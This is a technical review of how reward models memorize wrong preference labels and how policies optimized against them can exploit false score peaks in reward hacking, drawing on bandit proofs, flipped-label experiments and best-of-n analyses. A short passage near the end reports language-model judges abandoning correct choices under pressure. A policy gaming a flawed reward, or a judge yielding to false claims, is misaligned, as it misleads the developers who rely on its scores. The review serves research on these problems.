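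Morris and colleagues trained their models until they could store no more, whereas developers train reward models only briefly. The estimate is therefore of how much a reward model could store, and how much it actually stores depends on how often it is trained on each comparison and how much each update changes it. On ordinary text, Morris and colleagues' models memorized individual examples until they ran out of capacity, then relied more on reusable patterns. The labels in a preference dataset use far less than a reward model's capacity, so lack of space won't force it to drop stored errors.

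### Overfitting within an epoch or two

Developers have found that reward models overfit quickly. Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT reward model for a single epoch because further epochs clearly worsened its validation loss, while changing the learning rate by up to 50% had little effect.

The overlapping comparisons from their rankings made the problem worse. When a labeler ranks nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 comparisons. If a developer shuffles the comparisons into the dataset separately, one epoch can update the reward model on the same response eight times, and the model then overfits as if it had trained for several epochs.

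Ouyang and colleagues solved this by putting all comparisons for a prompt into a single batch element. The model scores each response once, the loss averages over all the comparisons, and the prompt contributes to only one update. This saves computation, since nine responses need nine passes through the model instead of 36. The change also improved accuracy and loss on validation data. Averaging also stops prompts with many responses from dominating the loss (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

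With rankings, a single mistake can also produce several wrong comparisons. If a labeler carelessly puts the worst of nine responses first, all eight comparisons that include it are wrong. A reward model can fit all eight by raising the score of that one response, which makes them easier to memorize than eight unrelated errors.

The AI company Cohere saw something similar with its Command A model. According to *Command A* (2025), reward models tend toward "high memorisation", and their performance collapses in a second epoch on the same data. Cohere trained its reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 better ones. The collapse suggests that the model memorized much of the data in its first pass, but it doesn't show whether wrong labels caused the collapse. A model that memorized only correct labels could also get worse on new data if it relied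 on details specific to its training examples.

### Memorization and overconfidence

Validation loss can also rise when a reward model has memorized no wrong labels. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a true score gap of 1. If the reward model's margin is also 1, its average loss on new labels is 0.58. If further training pushes the margin to 3, the loss rises to 0.86, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that scores both responses equally. The model still ranks A above B, so its accuracy hasn't changed. The loss rises only because the model has become overconfident, giving A a 95% chance of being chosen.

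If the reward model had instead memorized a label from the minority who preferred B, its margin might be −3, which would give a loss of 2.24. Both problems count as overfitting, but only the second makes the model score the worse response higher.

Reward models become overconfident because the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair with a single label keeps falling as the reward margin grows. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proves that fully minimizing the training loss can leave a very large loss on new comparisons when data are limited. With unlimited data from a fixed set of pairs, the same method would recover the true rewards.

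When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on the pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero and the model learned surface patterns. Performance improved when they used soft labels, which train the model to be less than certain. A training loss near zero therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorized individual examples, since a simple pattern may fit most of them.

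Developers can correct overconfidence after training. *WildReward* (2026) converted margins to probabilities with a formula fitted on half of a benchmark. On the other half, the predicted confidence differed from the actual accuracy by less than 3% on average. Rescaling can't correct a memorized wrong label, because shrinking every margin by the same factor leaves the worse response with the higher score.

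Accuracy is therefore a better sign of harmful memorization than loss, although it can also fall for other reasons. In InstructGPT, grouping the comparisons improved both accuracy and loss, so the earlier overfitting had involved more than overconfidence.

### Comparing models with and without a pair

A more direct way to measure memorization is to compare reward models that trained on a particular pair with models that did not. Counterfactual memorization (CM) is the difference between their average predictions:

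CM = E[p | pair in training data] − E[p | pair not in training data].

Here p = σ(margin) is the probability that a reward model gives to the recorded label, and E is an average over models trained on different subsets of the data. If p averages 0.95 for models trained on the pair and 0.90 for models trained without it, CM is 0.05, and training on the pair made little difference. If the averages are 0.90 and 0.30, CM is 0.60, and training on the pair reversed the ranking.

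The measure doesn't fully separate memorization from overconfidence. A rise from 0.68 to 0.98 gives a CM of 0.30, although the models would have ranked the pair correctly without seeing it.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied this measure to two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 people in 38 countries. In the first turn of a conversation, they rated responses from up to four of 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. The paper also uses 137,000 pairs from part of the second dataset, COMMUNITY. These come from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States, who each chose the best of four responses from a single language model.

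The researchers created 25 training subsets of each dataset and trained a reward model on each subset. Every pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. They left out all of a user's pairs together so that a model could not learn the user's taste from other conversations. The reward models started from a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters. The researchers trained them with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains added ones, in this case 22.5 million, or about 2% of the total.

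The researchers deliberately trained each reward model for three epochs to study memorization, although validation results were best after one. By the end, accuracy had fallen from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. The results therefore describe reward models that a careful developer would have stopped training earlier.

The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch. The drop at the start of the second epoch, when the model first sees repeated comparisons, suggests that it had retained some information about individual comparisons after seeing them once. Training for one epoch therefore limits memorization but probably doesn't prevent it.

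LoRA probably made the effect smaller. Verhoeven and colleagues cite several studies in which models trained with methods like LoRA memorized less than fully fine-tuned models with the same performance. They also repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model and fewer training runs. Its results correlated strongly with the smaller model's, and it memorized slightly more.

### Which pairs the reward models memorized

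The researchers plotted every pair on a memorization map. The horizontal axis shows the average p when the pair was in the training data, and the vertical axis shows the average p when it was not. Most pairs lay near the top right corner, which means the models predicted their labels well either way. Few pairs lay in the bottom right corner, which holds those the models got right only after training on them.

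To explain a pair's position, the researchers described each response with 84 features, such as length, politeness and emotional tone, and added information that came with the datasets. They then trained a small network to predict counterfactual memorization from the differences between the two responses. The network explained 39% of the variation in PRISM and about a third in COMMUNITY.

The models memorized pairs more when the user's two ratings were far apart than when they were close. A large gap strongly raised p when the pair was in the training data but barely affected it otherwise. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because an ideal reward model would learn general rules for obvious cases and memorize difficult ones. They suggest that the models lower their loss by widening the margin on pairs they can already rank.

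If that explanation is right, much of this memorization is overconfidence and would add little false reward, since the better response already had the higher score. The training method may also have contributed. For PRISM, the loss included an extra term, borrowed from Llama 2, meant to widen the margin on pairs with a large rating gap. The researchers had no such ratings for COMMUNITY, so they estimated the gap from prompts that several users had answered. This estimated gap was again the strongest predictor of memorization, but shared prompts made up only a small part of that dataset.

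**Accidents of data collection.** In PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models learned to favor the style of language models that users generally liked, so they had to memorize the pairs in which a usually disliked model won. In COMMUNITY, memorization was high for users with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics that would explain it.

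**Exceptions to simple rules.** The reward models learned that people usually prefer longer responses that do what the user asked, but applied this rule too widely. When the user preferred a shorter response or a refusal, the models tended to predict the label only if they had trained on the pair. In PRISM, many pairs in the bottom right corner of the map had a very brief winning response, sometimes a single word.

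The model can learn the rule without memorizing individual pairs, so it only needs to memorize the exceptions. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such rules can mislead a reward model on new data. Its 4-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model got 91.3% of the easy pairs in RM-Bench right but only 41.3% of the hard ones, where surface features are a poor guide to quality. Random guessing would get 50%.

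### Why memorized exceptions are not known errors

A memorized labeling error would appear in the bottom right corner of the map. Models that had not seen the pair would give the recorded label a low probability because they favor the better response, and training on the pair would raise that probability. But a correct label can also appear there. If a labeler sensibly prefers "Yes" to three paragraphs of padding, a reward model that favors length will have to memorize that choice too.

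Verhoeven and colleagues didn't insert known errors, so they can't tell how many of the memorized pairs were mislabeled. Their results support the narrower conclusion that reward models memorize labels that contradict the rules they have learned. Many labeling mistakes also contradict those rules, so the models probably memorize some of them. But memorization also preserves correct judgments that the rules miss, and a method that suppresses all memorization would lose these too.

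The measurements are also quite noisy, since each held-out average comes from only five models. And because the researchers left out whole users, part of the difference may reflect what a model learned from a user's other pairs. They think this is unlikely to matter much, because memorization varied far more within users than between them. As a rough guide to how much familiarity with a labeler helps, InstructGPT's reward models predicted the preferences of labelers from the training group with 72.4% accuracy and those of unfamiliar labelers with 69.6%.

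### Training on deliberately swapped labels

Researchers can test whether reward models memorize wrong labels by swapping some labels and checking whether the trained model agrees with the swapped ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* argues that ordinary training inevitably makes reward models memorize errors, because the expected loss is a weighted sum of the loss on the correct label and the loss on the wrong one. But when fewer than half the labels for a given kind of pair are wrong, that sum is smallest if the model still favors the better response. The model memorizes an error only if it fits the wrong label recorded for a particular pair, and measuring how often that happens requires an experiment.

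*WARM* (2024) trained small reward models to compare summaries of Reddit posts, using labels from a larger language model, with 25% of the training labels swapped. It then measured the models' accuracy separately on the swapped and unswapped pairs. The experiment was mainly a test of weight averaging, which reduced memorization, but the paper also reports results for the individual models.

Those results need a baseline, because a reward model that has memorized nothing will still agree with some wrong labels by mistake. The models got about 77% of new pairs right, so without memorization they should have agreed with about 23% of the swapped labels, assuming the training pairs were about as difficult as the new ones.

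| Training pairs | Agreement expected without memorization | Actual agreement with the training label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | about 77% | about 90% |
| Swapped labels | about 23% | about 45–49% |

The reward models therefore agreed with about twice as many wrong labels as their ordinary mistakes would explain. This is the clearest evidence that reward models memorize wrong comparisons. But memorization was far from complete, because the models still scored the truly better summary higher in more than half of the swapped pairs.

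Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, estimate memorization by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the most that memorization could have added. This gives (0.47 − 0.23)/(1 − 0.23), or about 31%, for the swapped labels and about 57% for the correct labels. Swapped labels are probably harder to memorize because they often contradict a clear preference, while the correct labels that a model initially gets wrong tend to belong to close pairs.

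The same experiment might give a different result on human data. The labels in *WARM* came from one language model, which probably applied a more consistent standard than a group of people would. A consistent standard is easier to learn, and the better a reward model learns it, the harder a contradictory label is to fit. In an experiment on collaborative reward modeling, suspect comparisons kept a high loss throughout training, which is some evidence against widespread memorization.

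Ideally, researchers would also measure how often the model agrees with the swapped labels after every epoch. Baygorrea and Gomes did this for a small network that classified handwritten digits, but similar measurements for reward models are hard to find. We can't infer from the digit results when a reward model would start to memorize, because a pretrained language model with billions of parameters may need far fewer epochs.

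### What accuracy on new pairs can reveal

Most other experiments with swapped labels test the reward model only on new, correctly labeled pairs. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), accuracy held up across datasets and model sizes until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. The models' confidence on new pairs moved toward 50% as the share of wrong labels grew.

Wu found a similar pattern in HH-RLHF. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the accuracy of an 86-million-parameter model by only 0.9 percentage points. Its average margin on new pairs fell by half once about 16% of the labels were wrong, compared with about 33% for a 2-billion-parameter model.

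A reward model that memorized nothing would behave in much the same way. In the earlier example with 20% flipped labels, the average loss was lowest at a margin of 1.39. The same calculation gives 0.85 at 30% and 0.41 at 40%. The margin shrinks but stays positive, so the model still ranks the pair correctly, but with less confidence. A model that had memorized many errors could also produce these results if the errors barely affected its scores for new responses.

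The same ambiguity remains after longer training. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model for five epochs after replacing half of its labels with random ones. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark fell from 84.3% to 75.7%. With entirely random labels, it was 53.2%, close to guessing. Five epochs would have given the model plenty of opportunity to memorize, but it still learned a useful general preference from the intact half of the labels.

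*PaTaRM* (2025) reports more damage, even at lower noise levels. A Bradley-Terry model's best performance declined steadily when 10% to 20% of the labels were wrong, which the paper describes as the model fitting the noisy data. But performance on new pairs could also decline because wrong labels leave the model with less correct information to learn from. Only the model's scores on the mislabeled pairs can show whether it memorized them.

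Experiments with random swaps may also underestimate how soon reward models fit human mistakes. *NoiseBench* (2024) compares real and simulated labeling errors in a task where language models identify names in text. Models trained on simulated errors at first agreed more with the correct labels than with the noisy ones, while models trained on real errors agreed more with the noisy labels from the beginning. As with the human errors in CIFAR-10N, some of this early fitting is probably not memorization. Learning an error as a pattern would be at least as serious for a reward model as memorizing it, because a pattern carries over to new responses more easily than an error stored for a single pair.

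## How one memorized comparison can distort the scores of new responses

When a reward model memorizes a wrong comparison, it scores one response from its training data too high. This does harm only if it changes which responses a policy produces. In a toy problem with three responses, one wrong label can be enough to make the policy produce the wrong response. A real reward model can score a practically unlimited number of responses, so the damage depends on how much the error affects the scores of other responses and how extensively the policy searches for high-scoring ones.

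### One label and three responses

*Iterative Data Smoothing* reduces the problem to a multi-armed bandit, a choice among a few options, called arms, with different rewards. Each arm is a possible response to the same prompt. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, while responses 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. Labelers compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times but responses 1 and 3 only once. Their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so response 1 wins each comparison with probability σ(1), or 73%.

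The thousand comparisons give a good estimate of the gap between responses 1 and 2, but response 3 appears in only one comparison, which it wins with probability 0.27. If it wins, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the score of response 3 grows. No other comparison limits that score, so fully minimizing the loss pushes it to infinity. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response then picks response 3 and earns a true reward of 0. If response 3 loses instead, its score falls without limit, which is just as inaccurate but doesn't mislead the policy.

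The effect is the same whether the lone label is a slip or a careful labeler's minority choice.

In the formal version, each of n comparisons has a 1/n chance of involving responses 1 and 3, so labelers compare response 3 about once on average, however large the dataset. The chance of exactly one such comparison is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), or about 37%, and response 3 wins it 27% of the time. By the theorem, for any n above 500 there is a three-armed bandit where, with probability at least 0.09, the fully fitted reward model's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. By a corollary, the unconstrained policy loses a full point of true reward with at least the same probability.

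The risk grows with the number of rarely compared responses. If ten responses like response 3 are each compared with response 1 once, the probability that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Collecting more data on other pairs doesn't reduce this risk.

### The same error under a KL penalty

Real scores are finite, and developers usually restrain the policy with a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes the penalized score gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model produces response 1 with probability 20%, response 2 with 79.9% and response 3 with 0.1%. The reward model scores them 1, 0 and 3, and only the score of response 3 is wrong.

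| Penalty β | Probability of response 3 | Average reward-model score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.33 | 63% | 2.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 93% | 2.86 | 0.06 |

At first, the policy mostly shifts probability from response 2 to response 1, because response 3 is too rare to have much effect. As the penalty weakens, the exponential outweighs this rarity and response 3 becomes the most likely. This is the pattern of overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

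The size of the error determines how small β must be for response 3 to overtake response 1. This happens when response 3's lead in score, divided by β, exceeds the logarithm of how many times rarer it is than response 1. It is 200 times rarer, and log 200 is 5.3, so a lead of 2 is enough once β falls below 0.38. A lead of 0.2 would require β below 0.038. If the score were unbounded, response 3 would overtake response 1 however large β was.

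*Iterative Data Smoothing* attributes overoptimization to this kind of chance variation in the labels, and possibly to bias as well. Chance variation can't be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found overoptimization even with error-free labels.

### What carries over to neural networks

Rare coverage carries over almost completely, since few responses appear in enough comparisons for correct labels to outweigh a wrong one.

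Unbounded scores carry over only in part. Nothing caps a reward model's scores, but developers usually stop training while they are still moderate.

The bandit's tabular reward model stores a separate score for each response, whereas a neural network computes all scores from shared parameters. Sharing parameters has two opposite effects. If response 3 resembles response 2, the many comparisons that response 2 lost also lower the score of response 3. But if the network fits the lone label anyway, the scores of new responses that resemble response 3 may rise too. The bandit example doesn't show this second effect, because its policy exploits the memorized response itself.

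### Reward hacking from partial coverage

The problem remains even when scores are bounded. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) study a similar bandit in which the true rewards and the policy's parameters all lie between 0 and 1. They analyze methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They make the task easier by supplying the correct parameters for responses 1 and 2, but the lone comparison still pushes the parameter for response 3 to its upper limit, so the policy chooses response 3 as often as response 1. Its average true reward is 0.42, compared with 0.58 for the best policy of this form. For any dataset of at least two comparisons, this failure occurs with probability at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%.

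Keeping the policy close to the reference model doesn't prevent the failure. In this example, the reference model gives all three responses equal probability. The faulty policy's KL divergence from it is 0.08, while the best policy's is 0.12, so a KL penalty would penalize the faulty policy less. The penalty protects against a bad response only if the reference model already gives that response low probability.

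Rashidinejad and Tian call this Type I reward hacking, in which a poor response with little coverage looks good by chance. In Type II, a good response with little coverage looks bad by chance, and the policy stops producing it. In their Type II example, the initial policy already favors the best response, but DPO reduces the policy's average true reward from 0.58 to 0.33 after one unlucky comparison. A memorized wrong comparison can cause both problems, because it raises the score of the worse response and lowers the score of the better one.

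Their analysis allows for comparisons collected from models other than the one in training, since developers often reuse such data. A response that the policy often produces can then be rare in the comparisons, which leaves few other labels to correct its score.

### Why a small average error does not protect

A reward model can score almost every response correctly and still fail when a policy searches for the highest score. Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's responses to a prompt are bad, but the reward model scores them above all others. Best-of-n returns a bad response whenever its samples include one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

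| Samples n | Chance of returning a bad response |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain one of the bad responses, so these errors lower accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. In a test set the size of HH-RLHF's (8,552 pairs), they would affect about 17 pairs. That test set already has 191 confirmed wrong labels, which would easily hide the difference.

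Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that errors in the reward model can cause a loss of true reward that grows roughly as ε√n. Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model's scores on the reference model's responses, and n is the number of responses sampled.

The square root appears when all the error falls on a few responses. If only 1/n of the responses have wrong scores, each of those scores must be off by ε√n for the root-mean-square error to be ε. Best-of-n then samples at least one such response about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, 1% of the responses could have scores that are one point too high. If those scores are higher than all the others, best-of-100 will usually return one of these responses.

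More samples also improve the chance of finding a truly good response. Huang and colleagues show that this benefit depends on coverage, meaning how likely the reference model is to produce the responses that a better policy would give. The best n balances the benefit against the growing risk of selecting an error, but developers may have no way to know that n for a particular prompt.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) instead measures how often the reward model misranks a random pair of responses. Best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely, so it can raise this error rate at most n-fold. For a reward model that misranks 0.1% of pairs, this limits the error rate to 1% at n = 10 but gives no guarantee at n = 1,000.

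They are more optimistic about best-of-n than Huang and colleagues because they judge it by its win rate against the reference model. A response much worse than the reference model's counts as one loss, the same as a slightly worse one. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best guarantee any method could offer on this measure. A memorized error that wins the selection 63% of the time would lower both the win rate and the average reward, so the choice of measure matters less in that case.

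Sriraman and Block also propose a safer variant, which picks a response at random from a fixed fraction of the highest-scoring samples. If that fraction is a tenth, no response becomes much more than ten times as likely, no matter how many samples one draws. In the example with 0.1% bad responses, the chance of returning one would level off at about 1%.

Reinforcement learning has no comparable fixed limit. In the earlier example with a KL penalty of 0.25, response 3 became more than 900 times as likely. These calculations assume that badly overrated responses exist, and don't show whether memorized comparisons produce enough of them.

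### Wrong labels and nearby mistakes

Research on image classifiers gives some idea of how far a memorized label's effect extends to other inputs. A network can fit wrong labels perfectly and still classify new images well, which researchers call benign overfitting. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) asked whether such overfitting is still benign when someone searches for mistakes. They measured adversarial error, the share of test images that an attacker can make the network misclassify by changing them slightly.

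Their theorem assumes that much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls, each containing a reasonable share of the data and only one true class. It also assumes that random errors flip each label with the same probability and that the classifier fits every label, right or wrong. With enough data, every ball contains a mislabeled example. The classifier gets that example wrong, so every other point in the ball is within one diameter of a mistake.

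The required amount of data depends on the number of balls. If 100 equally likely balls contain all the data and 5% of the labels are wrong, about 18,400 examples are enough for 99% confidence. With a million balls, it takes about 370 million.

To test the idea, the researchers took one image of a handwritten zero and one of a handwritten one, then added random noise to make 4,000 training images. They flipped some labels and trained a network until it fitted every label. When the images were noisy enough, some flip rates raised adversarial error considerably while ordinary test error stayed near zero. Most of the successful attacks lay close to mislabeled training images in the network's internal representation. The attacks succeeded less often early in training, before the network had fitted the wrong labels. With little noise, the images were too similar for the network to memorize the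 flipped labels, and both kinds of error stayed low.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved a more general result, without the assumption about balls, in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. For any bounded data distribution, if a classifier fits every label in a large enough dataset, at least a quarter of new examples lie close to a mistake. But the amount of data needed to guarantee this can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they estimate that the guarantee requires around 10^784 examples, although experiments show the effect with 50,000.

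They also prove that fitting wrong labels doesn't always make a classifier vulnerable. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that a classifier can fit each wrong label within a tiny region and be right almost everywhere else, even under attack. The proof covers up to 1.01^d examples in d dimensions. For d = 4,096, a common size for a language model's last layer, that is about 5 × 10^17 examples, far more than any preference dataset contains. Real responses aren't spread evenly over a sphere, so the proof doesn't show that reward models are safe, but it does show that memorizing errors isn't enough by itself to make them spread.

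Paleka and Sanyal think the effect of a memorized wrong label depends on how a neural network fills the gaps between training examples. In one of their constructions, a flexible classifier confines each wrong label to a tiny interval, while a less flexible one extends it over a wide region with no data. They suspect that neural networks behave more like the less flexible classifier. If reward models do too, a policy may run into these errors as optimization moves it toward unusual text.

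Results for linear models also depend on how the model is fitted. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, study linear models that have more parameters than examples and are fitted to noisy data using the smallest parameters that fit it. They prove that when such a model overfits benignly, it is always vulnerable to attack, even if the true function is not. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that linear classifiers trained to resist moderate attacks can fit wrong labels and still have nearly the lowest possible error, with or without an attack.

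Human labeling errors seem to create fewer vulnerable points than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N and found them almost as resistant to attack as networks trained on the original labels. Random errors at the same rate lowered resistance more. The photographs that people mislabeled tended to be unusual, with few others like them.

Wei and colleagues, by contrast, found that human errors reduced ordinary accuracy more. Both findings make sense if networks learn some human errors as general patterns and memorize others in parts of the data with few test images. An attack test that starts from ordinary images would then miss many memorized errors, but a policy that moves toward unusual responses might find them.

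Two differences limit the analogy with reward models. First, the theorems assume that the classifier fits every wrong label, but the models in *WARM* agreed with fewer than half of the swapped labels. Second, an attacker only has to cause a wrong classification, while a policy has to produce a response that scores higher than the alternatives.

### Is a memorized error too local to matter?

A memorized error may affect so few responses that a policy never finds it. Sanyal and colleagues describe an extreme case, a classifier that is right everywhere except on the mislabeled training examples. To exploit such an error in a reward model, a policy would have to repeat a training response word for word. If a response has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.5, the whole response has a probability of about 10^−60, so best-of-n would practically never sample it. A policy could in principle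 learn to produce it every time, but its KL divergence from the reference model would then be 139, compared with 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

A policy is more likely to produce a memorized response if it is short, as many of the winners in the memorized PRISM pairs are. If the reference model gives such a response with probability 1 in 10,000, best-of-1,000 sampling will include it about 10% of the time. But unless the error also affected scores on other prompts, it would matter only when the policy was given the same prompt again.

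There is some evidence that memorizing an example affects predictions for near-copies of it. Sanyal and colleagues looked for CIFAR-10 test images whose correct classification seemed to depend on a single training image. They used influence scores, which estimate how much training on one image changes the prediction for another. The paired images looked extremely alike and differed from the rest of the training set. But the researchers chose these pairs partly for their visual similarity, so the examples don't show whether the effect extends beyond near-copies.

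Near-copies are common in text too, such as stock refusals and apologies. If a labeler wrongly prefers a stock refusal, a policy could give nearly the same refusal to thousands of other prompts. But that refusal probably appears in many other comparisons, and their mostly correct labels would limit the error's effect. Memorized errors should be most dangerous for types of response that are rare in the comparisons but common in the policy's output. This mismatch can occur when the comparisons come from other models or when optimization has changed how the policy writes.

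The error must also be large enough to give a response the highest score. If the scores of ordinary responses follow a normal distribution, the highest of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 is 3.2 above it. An error that adds half a standard deviation to a mediocre response's score will rarely make it the highest. Many small, independent errors would act like the normally distributed noise in Gao and colleagues' theoretical discussion and only make optimization less effective.

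A controlled experiment could measure how far these errors spread and how large they are. Researchers would train several reward models with a set of correct labels and several more with those labels flipped. Each group needs several models because even models trained on identical data differ somewhat. The researchers would then compare the two groups' scores on paraphrases of the affected responses, on similar responses to other prompts and on unrelated text. They would also check how often a policy produces responses whose scores rise enough to beat the best ordinary ones. If only close paraphrases gain, and only slightly, the errors are probably too small and local to matter. If one in a thousand responses to new prompts gains several standard deviations, best-of-1,000 sampling will often select such a response.

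## Whether policies exploit errors that come from wrong labels

To test whether policies exploit labeling errors, researchers can flip some labels, train a reward model on the altered data and optimize a policy against it. If true quality suffers, there are at least three possible reasons. The flipped labels may have created false peaks, or groups of bad responses with very high scores. They may only have weakened the training signal, so that the policy improves less than it could have. Or they may have pushed the reward model toward crude rules, such as a preference for long answers. Only false peaks fit the argument about memorized comparisons, although a policy can also exploit a crude rule.

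### How false peaks differ from a weak signal

Best-of-n makes it fairly easy to tell false peaks from a weak signal. It picks the response at rank u with density n·u^(n−1), where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. For a given n, the average true quality of the responses it picks therefore depends only on how true quality varies with rank.

Suppose with an accurate reward model, the response at rank u has true quality u. With a weak signal, its quality is 0.4 + 0.2u, so high-ranking responses are only slightly better than low-ranking ones. With a false peak, quality is again u, except that the top 1% of responses are worthless.

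| Samples n | Accurate scores | Weak signal | False peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

When the signal is weak, extra samples improve quality a little and then stop helping, but they never make the result worse. A false peak instead causes quality to rise almost normally at first and then collapse. A crude rule can produce either pattern. For example, if longer answers are usually a little better but the longest ones ramble, selecting for length helps at first and then hurts.

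### Best-of-n with a quarter of the labels flipped

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) varied both the share of wrong labels and the amount of data. They used 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, all scored by a gold reward model, which Coste and colleagues had collected for a study of ensembles. From these responses they built sets of 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 comparisons, with two versions of each set, one with correct labels and one with 25% of the labels flipped. They trained small proxy reward models, with 44 million parameters, on every version using four random seeds. Each model trained for five epochs, which repeated each wrong label five times.

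In some runs with correct labels, true quality rose and then fell as n grew. The decline was more pronounced with flipped labels and with fewer comparisons.

The effect of dataset size is harder to interpret. Khalaf and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if true quality improves before it declines. In other runs, quality fell from the start, which is worse but doesn't count as hacking. They suggest that the errors of a proxy trained on more data may show up at small n, while a proxy trained on less data produces a misleading early gain. In a few runs with flipped labels, quality fell or stayed flat and then rose at large n. They leave explaining this pattern to future work.

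A proxy that had learned nothing would select responses at random and leave quality unchanged, so a weak signal can't explain the declines. To lower quality, a proxy must give high scores to responses that are worse than average. The flipped labels therefore seem to have created false peaks or made existing ones worse.

They may not have done this through memorization, because flipping labels also removes information. If 25% of labels are wrong, the better response wins 75% of the time instead of always, so its lead over an even split is half as large. Detecting this smaller lead takes about four times as much data. By this rough measure, 80,000 comparisons with 25% flips provide at most as much information as 20,000 correct ones. Since having fewer correct comparisons also made hacking worse, lost information could explain much of the effect.

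Khalaf and colleagues plot runs that could settle this, but they don't compare the proxies trained on 80,000 noisy comparisons with those trained on 20,000 correct ones, or those trained on 46,000 noisy comparisons with those trained on 10,000 correct ones. If the noisy proxies caused a steeper decline, the wrong labels did harm beyond the information they removed.

### What people did when their choices were swapped

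Wu's choice-blindness study first examines the people who produce the labels. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, they had to explain why the response shown was better. In four of these cases, the study showed them the response they had rejected, under a heading that presented it as their choice.

In one trial, the participant chose an answer that traced the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Participants missed 182 swaps. In 42 of these, their explanation drew on the response they were shown, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either response. In the other 69, it fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they seem to have remembered part of that response even though they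 didn't object.

The study suggests that many preferences are weak, and that asking labelers to review their own choices would catch few mistakes. It doesn't measure how many labels are wrong, because the swaps came after participants had chosen.

Replacing people with AI judges may not solve the problem. Wu told 15 language models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the error, but some relied on their earlier reasoning, which was still visible in the conversation. When Wu had the models first give their choice without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Under direct pressure to reconsider, the median model gave up its original choice 91.4% of the time.

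### Reward models that lose confidence

Wu then trained reward models on HH-RLHF with 0% to 50% of the labels flipped. Margins shrank much faster than accuracy. Flipping 30% of the labels lowered the 86-million-parameter model's accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points but changed how it ranked 20% of the test pairs. With 50% flipped, its accuracy was no better than guessing.

As the share of flipped labels grew, the reward model made fewer confident correct predictions on test pairs, but its confident wrong predictions did not increase. With the original labels, 39% of its predictions were both confident and correct, and at 50% flips almost none were. This looks like a weakening signal, since false peaks should show up as confident mistakes. However, a test on ordinary pairs would hardly detect a false peak that covers only rare responses.

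To test the reward models under optimization, Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and had each model choose the best. The model trained on the original labels provided the gold score. Selecting with a model trained on clean labels raised this score by 0.335. The gain shrank to roughly zero when 50% of the labels were flipped, so the flipped labels made selection useless but not harmful, as one would expect from a weak signal.

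Every proxy's own score kept rising with n, which Wu describes as an illusion of optimization. This rise isn't evidence of false peaks, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of 16, whatever the scores measure.

The experiment was also unlikely to find inflated scores if they are rare. If one response in a thousand has an inflated score, a set of 64 contains one only 6% of the time. The reward models trained for a single epoch, which limits memorization. The gold model learned from the original HH-RLHF labels and probably shares some of their errors, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of the added flips.

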